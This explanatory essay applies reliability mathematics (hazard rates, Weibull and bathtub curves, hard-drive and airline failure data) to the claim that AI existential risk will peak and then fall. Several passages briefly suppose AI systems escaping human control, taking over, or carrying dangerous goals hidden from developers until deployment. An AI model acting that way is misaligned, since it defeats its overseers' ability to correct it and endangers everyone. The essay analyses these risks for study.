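# Bathtub hazard curves and the claim that AI risk will peak and then fall

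## Hazard rates, survival and the time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent disaster, is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives the current period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Philosophers concerned with the long-term future have since adopted it, and many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think the most dangerous part of this period will be the transition to AI systems that outdo humans at most things.

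Reliability engineers use a curve with a similar drop. Many products fail often when new, seldom in middle life and often again in old age, so a graph of their failure rate looks like a bathtub seen from the side. The AI transition could be compared to the steep left wall of the bathtub, with a long safe stretch to follow. Whether this comparison is sound depends on how the danger changes over time and how much of it accumulates along the way. Engineers, actuaries and medical statisticians share a set of tools for such questions that require little more than school mathematics.

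### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a failure or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Very few people die at age 105 because very few reach it, but the hazard rate at that age is high because it is calculated only for those who do. Engineers call the same quantity the failure rate, and actuaries call it the force of mortality.

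Hazards add up. The hazard rate summed over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of surviving the period is

S = exp(−H)

where exp(−H) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. To see where the formula comes from, cut the period into many short slices. Surviving the period means surviving every slice, so the survival probabilities of the slices multiply. A slice with a small hazard x has a survival probability of 1 − x, which is very nearly exp(−x), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The sum of all those small hazards is H.

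*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies this method to AI development. In its worked example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

The gap between the cumulative hazard H and the probability of catastrophe grows over longer periods. With a constant hazard of 1% a year for a century, H is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%. The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 63%, not the 100% that adding up the annual percentages would give. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of ln 4, or about 1.386.

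A constant hazard produces a half-life, as in radioactive decay. At 1% a year, the probability of survival halves every 69 years, however long the subject has already lasted. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to AI systems doing tasks. In this case, time is how long a human would need for the task, and "death" is the agent's failure. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. A hazard can therefore be measured over something other than calendar time, and the choice matters a good deal for AI.

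### When a falling hazard is enough

If the hazard stays constant above zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and the probability of survival S tends to zero. A lasting chance of survival requires a hazard that falls fast enough to keep H finite.

Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and decays exponentially with a time constant of 20 years, so that it falls to 37% of its previous value every 20 years. The total hazard over all future time is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the probability of survival never drops below exp(−0.4), or 67%. The probability of surviving the first century is nearly twice as high as it would be with a constant hazard of 1% a year, even though the initial hazard is double.

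If the hazard falls more slowly, catastrophe can still be certain in the end. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and shrinks as 1/t, with t counted so that today is year 100. The hazard is 0.5% a year a century from now and 0.1% nine centuries from now. But each time t doubles, the cumulative hazard grows by ln 2 and the probability of survival halves, so the total hazard is infinite and the probability of survival falls towards zero. If the hazard instead shrinks as 1/t², from the same 1% a year, the total is exactly 1 and the probability of survival levels off at 37%.

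| Hazard rate | Total over all time | Survival, 100 years | Survival, 1,000 years | Survival, 10,000 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | infinite | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 2% a year, decaying exponentially over 20 years | 0.4 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% a year, falling as 1/t | infinite | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1% a year, falling as 1/t² | 1 | 61% | 40% | 37% | 37% |

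Lasting survival thus depends on whether the total hazard over all future time is finite. The hazard rate must fall for the total to be finite, but a fall does not guarantee it.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) expresses a finite total risk as a number of years at the starting hazard. If the hazard shrinks to a fraction b of its previous value every year, an endless future carries the same risk as 1/(1 − b) such years. With b = 0.6, that is 2.5 "years at risk". The exponential example above gives 20.

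*What is existential security* quotes a similar example from the philosopher Toby Ord that uses centuries instead of years. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little over 90%. The hazard formula gives the same answer, since the risks sum to about 0.1 and exp(−0.1) is 90.5%.

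Long-run survival is much less likely if the hazard rate has a floor above zero. Adding a constant 0.01% a year (a hundredth of the rate in the first row of the table) to the exponential example adds 1 to the cumulative hazard over 10,000 years, which lowers survival from 67% to about 25%. Over 100,000 years, survival falls almost to zero. *Survival Strategies* concludes that a plan for permanent survival must eliminate every constant source of total destruction and leave only sources that keep declining.

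If the future has an end, a constant annual risk can be tolerable, provided it is low enough for the length of time anyone cares about. *What is existential security* points out that a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over the trillion years until the last stars die. But the required level is very low, and a risk that is "low compared with today" could still be many orders of magnitude too high.

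### Existential catastrophe and the time of perils

The hazard in question is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The latter includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a lasting dystopia with no way out. Definitions vary slightly between writers. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares several and discusses whether the catastrophe has to be a specific event. This matters for hazard calculations because a slow slide into a permanent dystopia, unlike extinction, may have no clear date at which the "failure" happened. Permanence does suit the mathematics, because survival formulas describe events that can happen only once.

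In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined that on many planets a species discovers science and soon builds devices that can alter its world. Some civilisations set limits on what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought that a species on Earth could now, for the first time, wipe itself out or settle other worlds. He concluded that humanity's short-term prospects were worse, and its long-term prospects better, than a calculation from the age of the species alone would suggest.

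The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view for decades, and MacAskill (2020) collects the passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* In 1984 Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that if humanity acts wisely in those centuries, it will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", after which its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. The only argument MacAskill found was in a 2015 talk, where Parfit suggested that things will be less critical once people have spread out into space.

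In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gave a best guess of about 1 in 100 for the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century, and 1 in 6 for the risk of existential catastrophe in the current century. Ord called the current level unsustainable and argued that a period of such high risk cannot last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or be destroyed in a catastrophe.

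The arithmetic supports Ord on the last point. A constant risk of 1 in 6 per century leaves a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. A high hazard therefore cannot last long in a surviving world, whether or not anyone finds a way to lower it. But the period could also be short because it ends in catastrophe. Ord does think humanity will probably survive, on the separate ground that people cause these risks and can therefore address them. Ord expects the risk to be even higher next century if humanity doesn't make a serious effort.

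Thorstad (2022), a critic of the time of perils hypothesis, gives its most precise statement in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Under the hypothesis, existential risk stays high for several centuries and then, if humanity survives them, falls to a low level. Thorstad calls the level after the drop post-peril risk, and models how much the value of reducing risk today depends on it. The hypothesis makes two claims, that risk is high and that it will later fall, and evidence for the first claim does not support the second. For example, the near misses of the Cold War could show that the hazard has been high without showing that it will fall.

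MacAskill makes a related point by stressing the word "unusual". The risk might be high now but higher later, in which case some future century is the most perilous one. Or it might stay high indefinitely, in which case humanity should not expect a very long future. Someone could accept Ord's estimate for this century and still hold either of these views instead of the time of perils hypothesis.

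### The AI version

Sagan and Parfit were thinking of several technologies, starting with nuclear weapons. The AI version puts the peak at the transition to AI systems that humans might fail to control. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humans control the rest of the world because of their mental abilities, and that if machines come to exceed those abilities, it is not obvious why humans would remain in control. He estimated the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at about 10% over the century, more than half of his 1 in 6 total.

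McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that cumulative risk will rise sharply when someone creates the first superintelligent AI. It will then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent all further ones. When cumulative risk stops rising, the hazard rate has fallen back to nearly zero.

Much of the claim that AI risk will peak and then fall is true by definition. McAleese defines an aligned superintelligence as one that is not itself a source of existential risk, and adds that it would be powerful enough to remove the other sources. The hazard is therefore low if humanity survives and has such a system. It is less clear that extinction and survival with an aligned superintelligence are the only possible outcomes. People might survive the first superintelligence because it was weaker than they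 feared or because they contained it, while stronger systems were still on the way. In that case, the hazard would not have fallen.

The peak in some AI scenarios is very steep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes a 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That probability covers a takeoff at full speed, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), puts the length of that period at 18 months. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which averages 0.077 a month over 18 months. Ord's 1 in 6, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.00015 a month, some 500 times less. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much danger a short peak can hold, because the 75% is an input to an example and covers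 catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, which need not amount to existential catastrophe.

### State hazard and step hazard

State risks grow the longer we wait, while step risks come from making a transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though the distinction had been mentioned a few times before.

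A patient with a weakened artery faces two kinds of hazard. The artery might burst, and the chance of a rupture adds up with every year it goes unrepaired. This is a state hazard, a danger that accumulates with time spent in a risky condition. An operation would repair the artery but could itself go wrong, and that risk depends far more on the surgeon and the preparation than on how many hours the operation takes. This is a step hazard, a danger that comes from making an advance, however long the advance takes. If the artery has a 1% chance of rupturing each year, waiting for a better technique is worthwhile only as long as each year of medical progress lowers the risk of surgery by more than one percentage point.

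Asteroids are a standard example of a state hazard for humanity. Nuclear war is another, since the chance that one breaks out grows with every year the weapons are kept ready. The creation of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest step hazard. McAleese roughly guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while a year of exposure to natural hazards adds 0.0001%. Natural hazards alone are therefore no reason to hurry to build superintelligence, but human-made hazards could be if they added more than one percentage point a year.

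The two 2026 papers apply the distinction within AI development. State hazard comes from the models people already use and builds up month by month, at a rate that depends on how capable those models are. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways its developers cannot foresee. It builds up with each unit of capability gained, however many months the gain takes. The hazard rate in any month is therefore the state hazard plus the step hazard per unit of capability multiplied by the speed at which capability is advancing.

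If developers move twice as fast, the step part of the peak becomes twice as high and half as wide, so the cumulative step hazard stays the same. Going slower means spending longer with each model, which adds state hazard, but it also gives safety researchers time to learn things that lower both hazards for every later model. Which effect is larger depends on how productive safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* concedes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

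A complete pause reduces the step hazard to zero while it lasts, but the state hazard from models already in use continues. If nobody lowers that state hazard, the total hazard never falls below it, and the probability of survival falls toward zero over the long run.

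## How early defects, chance and ageing produce a bathtub curve

Products fail for several unrelated reasons. A bathtub curve is the sum of a hazard that falls, one that stays flat and one that rises, so no single process has to follow the whole curve.

### Defects, shocks and wear

Some units leave the factory with a hidden fault, such as a weak solder joint, and tend to fail soon after first use. Each failure leaves fewer defective units in service, so the hazard among the remaining units falls even though none of them has improved. Engineers call this early phase infant mortality, a name that goes back to the actuaries who made the first such curves. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, puts its usual length at several weeks to a few months.

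Random shocks cause failures at any age. A micrometeoroid is as likely to hit a new satellite as an old one, so this hazard stays constant with age. According to NIST, most systems spend most of their lives in the phase where such failures dominate.

Eventually ageing becomes the main cause of failure, in a phase engineers call wear-out. For example, repeated heating and cooling fatigues solder joints, and the damage accumulates. A rule of thumb called Miner's rule treats each cycle as using up a fraction of the joint's life. If a joint can stand 10,000 cycles of a given size, one cycle uses a ten-thousandth. The joint is likely to fail when the fractions add up to about 1. It gets closer to that limit as it ages, so the hazard rises.

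*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a design study for computers in orbit, includes failures from early defects, chance and ageing. The early failures include connectors damaged by launch vibration that break only once the equipment starts operating.

### The formula and a worked example

For a unit of age t, the total hazard is

h(t) = h_defects(t) + h_shocks + h_ageing(t)

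The hazards add because a unit survives only if it escapes every cause of failure, so the survival probabilities for the separate causes multiply, as they do for successive slices of time. NIST compares the causes to runners in a race who may not look at each other, and the unit fails when the first runner finishes. This assumes that the causes act independently. If a worn seal lets in moisture that speeds up corrosion, adding the separate hazards gives the wrong answer.

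Engineers usually describe each cause with a Weibull hazard, which has a shape k and a scale s:

h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

The cumulative hazard is (t/s)^k. It reaches 1 at age s, by which time 63% of units have failed, whatever the shape.

When k is below 1, the hazard falls with age. At k = 0.5, it halves each time the age quadruples. When k is 1, the hazard is constant at 1/s. When k is above 1, the hazard rises with age. Each time the age doubles, the hazard doubles at k = 2 and quadruples at k = 3. In an example from NIST, car fuel pumps have a shape k of 1.5 and a scale s of 8,000 hours of use. A pump that runs 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours after five years. Its cumulative hazard at that point is 0.5^1.5, or 0.354, so about 30% of pumps have failed.

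A bathtub needs at least one term with k below 1 and one with k above 1. Researchers who simulate data storage have often used a standard bathtub for hard drives, and Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, give its constants. The shapes are 0.5, 1 and 3, and the scales come to about 2,510, 100 and 13.7 years. Put into the Weibull formula, these numbers give a hazard, in percent a year, of roughly

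h(t) = 1/√t + 1 + 0.117t²

| Age | Defects | Shocks | Ageing | Total hazard, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.46 | 1 | 0.001 | 4.46 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| 1.35 years | 0.86 | 1 | 0.21 | 2.07 |
| 4 years | 0.50 | 1 | 1.87 | 3.37 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 1 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The total hazard is lowest when the defect hazard is falling as fast as the ageing hazard is rising. Setting the two rates equal gives 0.5/t^1.5 = 0.234t, so t is 1.35 years, or about 16 months. At that age, defects still cause about four times as many failures as ageing. The shock hazard raises the bottom of the tub but doesn't change when the minimum comes.

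A bathtub curve need not have a flat bottom. *Preventive Maintenance of a Two-Unit Priority Standby System with Repair* (Carballo, Crespo Navas and Valdés, 2026) requires only that the hazard falls up to some age and rises after it. It also defines the opposite shape, an upside-down bathtub, in which the hazard rises to a peak and then falls.

### Burn-in

A manufacturer can't always find defective units by inspection, but it can run every unit for a while before sale so that the weak ones fail in the factory, a practice called burn-in. The units that customers receive have already passed through part of their infant mortality period.

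Without burn-in, the standard drive from the table has about a 3.0% chance of failing in the customer's first year. With a month of burn-in, 0.7% of drives fail before sale, and the first-year failure rate of the rest drops to 2.5%. A burn-in of nearly a year would bring the rate down to about 2.1%, the lowest it can go. With longer burn-in the rate rises again, and a drive run for five years before sale would have a 4.9% chance of failing in the customer's first year.

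*Bathtub functions and burn-in* (1999) examines the general principle behind this result, that burn-in should end no later than the age at which the hazard starts to rise. In practice, manufacturers usually end it much sooner because of its cost. The best length depends on what the manufacturer wants to optimise, and *Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997) surveys the possible criteria.

Testing each drive for a month would take too long, so manufacturers often use heat to speed up the test. For one typical chemical failure process, NIST calculates that parts age 133 times as fast at 125°C as at 25°C, so a month of normal use takes about five and a half hours. But each failure process speeds up by a different factor, so a test equivalent to a month of use for the defects may be equivalent to a much longer period for some other part of the unit.

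Burn-in works only if the hazard is falling. If it is constant, the survivors are no more reliable than the units that went in, and the manufacturer has lost some stock for nothing. Burn-in also leaves the cause of the defects in place. A company that finds out why its solder joints are weak can fix the process and stop testing every unit.

### How common the shape is

Hard drives provide some of the best evidence on real failure rates. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes daily records of the drives in its data centres. Amer and Long analysed the records from April 2013 to June 2026, which cover 504,624 drives of known age across 99 models. These drives ran for 2.0 million drive-years and had 31,881 failures, including drives that Backblaze removed because they seemed about to fail.

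Some drives were already running when the records began, and most had not failed when their records ended. Amer and Long therefore counted each drive only over the ages at which Backblaze had observed it. A drive that first appears at age three is left out of the estimate for new drives, because it would not be in the data if it had failed earlier. They also fitted their models to the data up to the end of one year and tested them on the next year's data, nine times in a row.

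Dividing their failures by their drive-years gives the hazard at each age:

| Age of drive | Drive-years | Failures | Failures per 100 drive-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3 | 367 | 107 | 29 |
| Days 4–30 | 24,347 | 539 | 2.2 |
| Days 31–91 | 73,664 | 860 | 1.2 |
| Day 92 to 1 year | 332,479 | 3,275 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 years | 413,511 | 5,458 | 1.3 |
| 2–4 years | 621,515 | 9,957 | 1.6 |
| 4–6 years | 357,637 | 7,265 | 2.0 |
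| 6–8 years | 136,716 | 3,650 | 2.7 |
| 8–10 years | 42,643 | 770 | 1.8 |

Up to age eight, this is a lopsided bathtub whose left side is very high and very narrow. A rate of 29 failures per 100 drive-years means only about a 1 in 400 chance of failure over three days, and the first three months of life account for less than 5% of all failures.

Two Weibull terms describe the pattern well, one with a shape of 0.28 for early failures and one with a shape of 1.57 for wear-out. When Amer and Long fitted a third term to the pooled data, the fit did not improve. In these drives, a falling hazard overlaps with a rising one, with no separate flat phase, and the fitted curve reaches its lowest point at a little over five months. Doubling a drive's age raises the wear-out hazard by only about half, whereas in the standard bathtub it quadruples the hazard.

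The standard bathtub curve had the right general shape, but its numbers were therefore wrong almost everywhere. It predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred, and it fitted the pooled records far worse than a constant hazard did. It implies that 58% of drives last ten years, while the estimate from the records is 81% for an average model.

The shape is less certain for any particular drive model. Among models with at least 500 drive-years of use, the worst had about 95 times the hazard of the best. Amer and Long found that one shared age curve, scaled up or down, fit only about half of the twelve models with the most failures. When they fitted a single Weibull distribution to each of 21 models, the shape parameters ranged from 0.57, which means the hazard only falls, to 4.04, which means it rises steeply. The drop after age eight in the table may also reflect the mix of models. Backblaze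 retires drives in large batches, and if it retired the worst models early, the oldest drives in the records would be unusually reliable.

Published descriptions of hard drive failure have changed. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015), which compares human mortality with the failure of machines, gives drive failure rates of 5% a year for the first 18 months, 1.4% for the next 18 and 12% after that, which form a classic bathtub curve. Backblaze described a similar curve in 2013. By 2021 it reported that the high early failure rate had almost disappeared, and in 2025 it wrote that it had really seen only variation between drive models.

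Aircraft parts gave engineers an earlier reason to doubt the curve. In 1978 Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published a report that sorted the airline's parts into six patterns by how their hazard changed with age. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* lists the shares:

| Pattern | How the hazard changes with age | Share |
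|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | High, then low, then high again | 4% |
| Wear-out | Flat or slowly rising, then a steep rise | 2% |
| Fatigue | Slow, steady rise | 5% |
| Initial break-in | Low when new, then a quick rise to a flat level | 7% |
| Random | Flat throughout | 14% |
| Infant mortality | High when new, then low | 68% |

Some accounts, including that one, treat these as shares of failures. According to ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, they are shares of part types, 89% of which had no wear-out zone. A part type that failed often would therefore count the same as one that seldom failed.

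Although only 4% of items followed a bathtub curve, 72% had a high hazard when new, because another 68% followed an infant mortality curve. Most of these items showed no later rise in hazard. Zabawski (2018) points out in *Failure probability curves* that the two curves look the same until the part gets old, so some of the 68% might have worn out if the airline had kept them in service long enough.

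Later studies found a similarly small share of equipment with a full bathtub curve. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports 3–4% across the United Airlines study, a 1973 study and a 1982 Navy study. The Navy's other results differed. About 20% of its equipment had an identifiable wear-out period, which the Navy's analysts attribute partly to corrosion at sea. Most of the equipment showed no infant mortality, because the Navy tests its ships and their equipment and runs them in before they enter service. This burn-in meant the early failures happened before the records began.

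These findings seem to conflict with NIST's statement that most products follow a bathtub curve. Part of the explanation is probably that the curve describes mixed populations better than single types of part. If some parts fail early, some at random and some from age, their combined failure rate can follow a bathtub curve even though few of the parts do individually. The combined failure rate of the Backblaze fleet looks like this.

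### Finding a unit's place on the curve

A machine that is still running has never failed, so its own history gives an engineer very little evidence that it has got past its early failures and reached the safe middle of its life. The engineer has to estimate the hazard curve from many similar machines whose ages and failures were recorded, and then find this machine's age on that curve.

NIST explains that the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Suppose 10 units in a group fail in their first year and 5 in their second, with about the same number running each year. The hazard seems to have halved, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a drop from 100 failures to 50. Very reliable products are therefore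 the hardest to assess, because they produce so few failures.

A part's age can be hard to establish. In Reliabilityweb's account, Navy analysts could not use a submarine's age for its parts, because crews had replaced many of them at different times. The analysts had to find out when each part was last new. They also had to count every part that could have failed, including those that never did, and discard reports too vague to show whether a part had failed.

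It also helps if the units went into use at different times. Companies tend to buy a given model of drive over only a year or two, so its drives are all about the same age. When many of them fail in the same year, Amer and Long cannot clearly tell whether the drives have worn out or something happened to them that year. Such bad years are common. For well-observed drive models, forecast ranges that should have contained 95% of the annual failure counts contained only 44% without an allowance for bad years, and 92% with one.

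The right-hand side of the curve is usually the least certain, because few units are observed long enough to reach it. Only 2% of the operating time in the Backblaze data comes from drives more than eight years old. Models with very similar predictions for the next three years differ by up to 18 percentage points in their estimates of 15-year survival. Texas Instruments is a large chip maker, but its *Reliability terminology* says it is rare to have enough short-term and long-term failure data to calibrate a bathtub curve for a product.

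### Repairs and upgrades

Everything so far applies to things that fail only once, such as light bulbs or drives that are discarded when they break. For machines that are repaired and can fail again, NIST uses "repair rate" to mean the number of failures per unit of time. It reserves "hazard rate" for first failures.

The repair rate of a single machine can also follow a bathtub curve. *Bayesian non-parametric specification of bathtub shaped hazard rate functions* (Arnold, Chukova and Hayakawa, 2023) uses the example of a loading machine in a Swedish mine, which broke down often when new, seldom in middle life and often again towards the end. The early fall in its repair rate means that the machine itself was breaking down less often, whereas the hazard in a batch of light bulbs falls because the bad bulbs drop out.

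A common model for this sets the expected number of failures by time t to at^b. The machine is improving if b is below 1 and deteriorating if b is above 1. For example, with b = 0.5, a machine that fails 10 times in its first 100 hours will fail about 10 more times over the next 300. The algebra is nearly the same as for a Weibull hazard, but NIST warns against calling the model a "Weibull process" because the name makes it easy to confuse the two situations.

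A repair can leave a machine as good as new, better than new or worse. A new machine may have a high hazard, so making an older one as good as new can make it more likely to fail. Carballo and colleagues prove that this can happen in a system with a main unit and a backup. If the main unit's hazard only ever falls, taking it out of service for scheduled renewal makes the whole system fail sooner on average, because each renewal brings back the higher hazard of a new unit.

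Nowlan and Heap, as quoted in WBDG, a US guide to building design, concluded that a fixed limit on operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". Airlines had long assumed that more frequent overhauls made equipment safer. Zabawski reports that in several studies more preventive maintenance led to more failures, many of them early failures in newly installed parts.

Upgrades make the curve even harder to use, because the new part may differ from the old one. In Turyshev's reference design for an orbital data centre, planned upgrades outnumber replacements of failed or worn parts by more than four to one, and the computing hardware is replaced every three to five years. Much of that hardware would be replaced before it wore out, and each new generation would bring its own early failures.

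Earlier versions can also be a poor guide to the next one. Amer and Long tried to predict failures in drive models that had no track record, using the manufacturer, capacity and other features those models shared with older ones. Over nine years of tests, they predicted 769 failures, and 126 occurred. Most of the error came from two Seagate models in 2020, which had 43 failures against a forecast of 587.

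## Where the bathtub fits the AI transition and where it does not

In the AI transition, the bathtub curve's infant mortality phase would be the first years with powerful AI that people understand poorly, when hidden faults come to light and some could be fatal. Useful life would be a long, stable period of low risk for those who survive the first phase. Wear-out would be a slow decay late in that period, for example of the institutions that keep the risk low.

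Reliability engineers have already applied the bathtub curve to the life of a single AI system. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of early failure. Tay began posting offensive tweets in 2016 because its developers had not foreseen how people would talk to it. The example of random failure is the Uber self-driving car that struck a jaywalking pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a situation its training had not covered. For wear-out failure, the post describes a recommendation system that learns from its users' clicks until it offers them little that is new.

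A company can learn from failures like these and carry on. Applying the same phases to a whole civilisation is a much larger step, and for now only an analogy to test.

| Phase | A product | One AI system | The AI transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | Defective units fail soon after first use | Flaws in design or training data show up | First years with powerful, poorly understood AI |
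| Useful life | Chance failures, at a low rate | Inputs that nobody expected | A long period of low risk |
| Wear-out | Parts fatigue and corrode | The world drifts away from the training data | Slow decay of institutions or of human control |

The analogy fits best in the top row of the table and is harder to defend in the other rows. A weak solder joint is already weak when the drive leaves the factory, and an AI model with dangerous goals would already have them when its training ends. In both cases, use exposes a fault that inspection missed.

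### A hump and a bathtub

A graph of the time of perils that ran from the Stone Age to a safe future would be an upside-down bathtub, with the hazard low, then high, then low again. For most of human history, only natural disasters could have ended the species. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts this natural hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the current century averages about 0.18% a year, which is more than 1,500 times as high.

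The predicted curve of AI risk looks like the left side of a normal bathtub only if the graph starts when advanced AI arrives. A hard drive has an obvious first day, but someone has to choose one for the AI transition. If the hazard keeps rising for some years after the first powerful systems appear, as it does in several models of the takeoff period, the graph has to start even later, at the peak. Any curve that rises and then falls looks like the left side of a bathtub if the graph starts at its peak, so the resemblance is weak evidence for anything.

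The horizontal axis also fits the AI transition poorly. A bathtub curve plots hazard against age, and a batch of new drives gets safer just by running. In the simplest model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse, the hazard depends instead on how advanced technology is. If progress stops at a dangerous level, the hazard stays the same and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A civilisation in this model becomes safer only by reaching a level of technology with a lower hazard, if one exists.

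Their fuller model produces a hump-shaped hazard curve, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a curve in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. In one simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year at the date representing today and is still rising. It later peaks, then falls towards zero and never rises again. The simulated chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

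Other versions of the time of perils hypothesis also leave out the right side of the bathtub. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Thorstad models the hypothesis as a constant high risk for some number of centuries, followed by a constant low risk forever.

Of the six United Airlines patterns, infant mortality is the closest match to both curves, so an engineer would probably not call either one a bathtub. But Zabawski warned that the infant mortality pattern looks the same as a bathtub until the part gets old.

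Even the infant mortality pattern may not fall fast enough for humanity to survive in the long run. Its standard formula, a Weibull hazard with a shape below 1, falls for ever, but the total hazard over all time is infinite, so eventual extinction is almost certain. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper on the search for signs of alien technology, uses Weibull curves for the lifetimes of civilisations, with a scale of 1,000 years in its illustration. With that scale and a shape of 0.5, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 4% chance of lasting 10,000 and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000. Anyone who expects humanity to last for millions of years must therefore assume that the hazard falls more steeply than this.

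### A thousand years after the peak

Suppose the transition lasts 15 years, with a hazard of 2% a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.30, so 74% of such worlds survive the transition. The table shows what happens to them under three assumptions about the years that follow. Each percentage includes the risk from the first 15 years.

| Hazard after the transition | Survival after 100 more years | After 500 | After 1,000 | After 2,000 |
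|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 73% | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| 0.1% a year | 67% | 45% | 27% | 10% |
| 0.01% a year, rising by 0.0002 percentage points each year | 73% | 55% | 25% | 1% |

A hazard of 0.1% a year adds 1.0 to the cumulative hazard over 1,000 years, more than three times what the peak added. People who had lived through the peak might well consider that rate safe, because it is a twentieth of the peak rate.

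The rising hazard is harder to notice. After a century it has reached 0.03% a year, and survival is less than one percentage point below the flat case. For the first 900 years, a world on this path is more likely to have survived than one with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year. By year 1,000 the hazard is 0.21% a year, about a tenth of the peak, but the slow rise has added 1.0 to the cumulative hazard. The 15 dangerous years account for about a fifth of the total by then.

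An argument for the time of perils hypothesis that covers only the fall in risk after the transition therefore leaves out most of the danger in the last two rows.

### What might wear out

Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* credits computerised design and maintenance with nearly eliminating the right side of the bathtub for aircraft. Software doesn't corrode, and a stored AI model stays identical to the one its developers finished training. If the AI transition has a wear-out phase, it is probably the society around the AI that ages.

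In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead imagines a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of the trust between citizens and governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars that weakened governments cannot contain.

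The hazard here is the rate of severe shocks multiplied by the chance that the world never recovers from one. Even if shocks are no more frequent than before, the hazard rises if each one is harder to recover from. For example, if a severe global shock comes once every 50 years on average, and the chance of never recovering from it climbs steadily from 0.5% to 10.5% over a thousand years, the hazard rises exactly as shown in the table.

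Kasirzadeh's scenario runs much faster than that. If society decayed this badly by 2040, the decay would overlap with the transition to advanced AI, and there might be no safe period between them. Amer and Long found a similar pattern in hard drives, where early failures and wear-out overlap with no flat phase.

It is a thought experiment, though, and includes no estimate of how fast resilience is falling. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through repetition and feedback in everyday AI use, even if no single event breaks a rule. It also presents its trajectory as an illustration, not as evidence that AI systems generally follow it.

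Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect shocks to spread, but a weaker reason to expect them to be permanent, since most of what the pandemic disrupted recovered.

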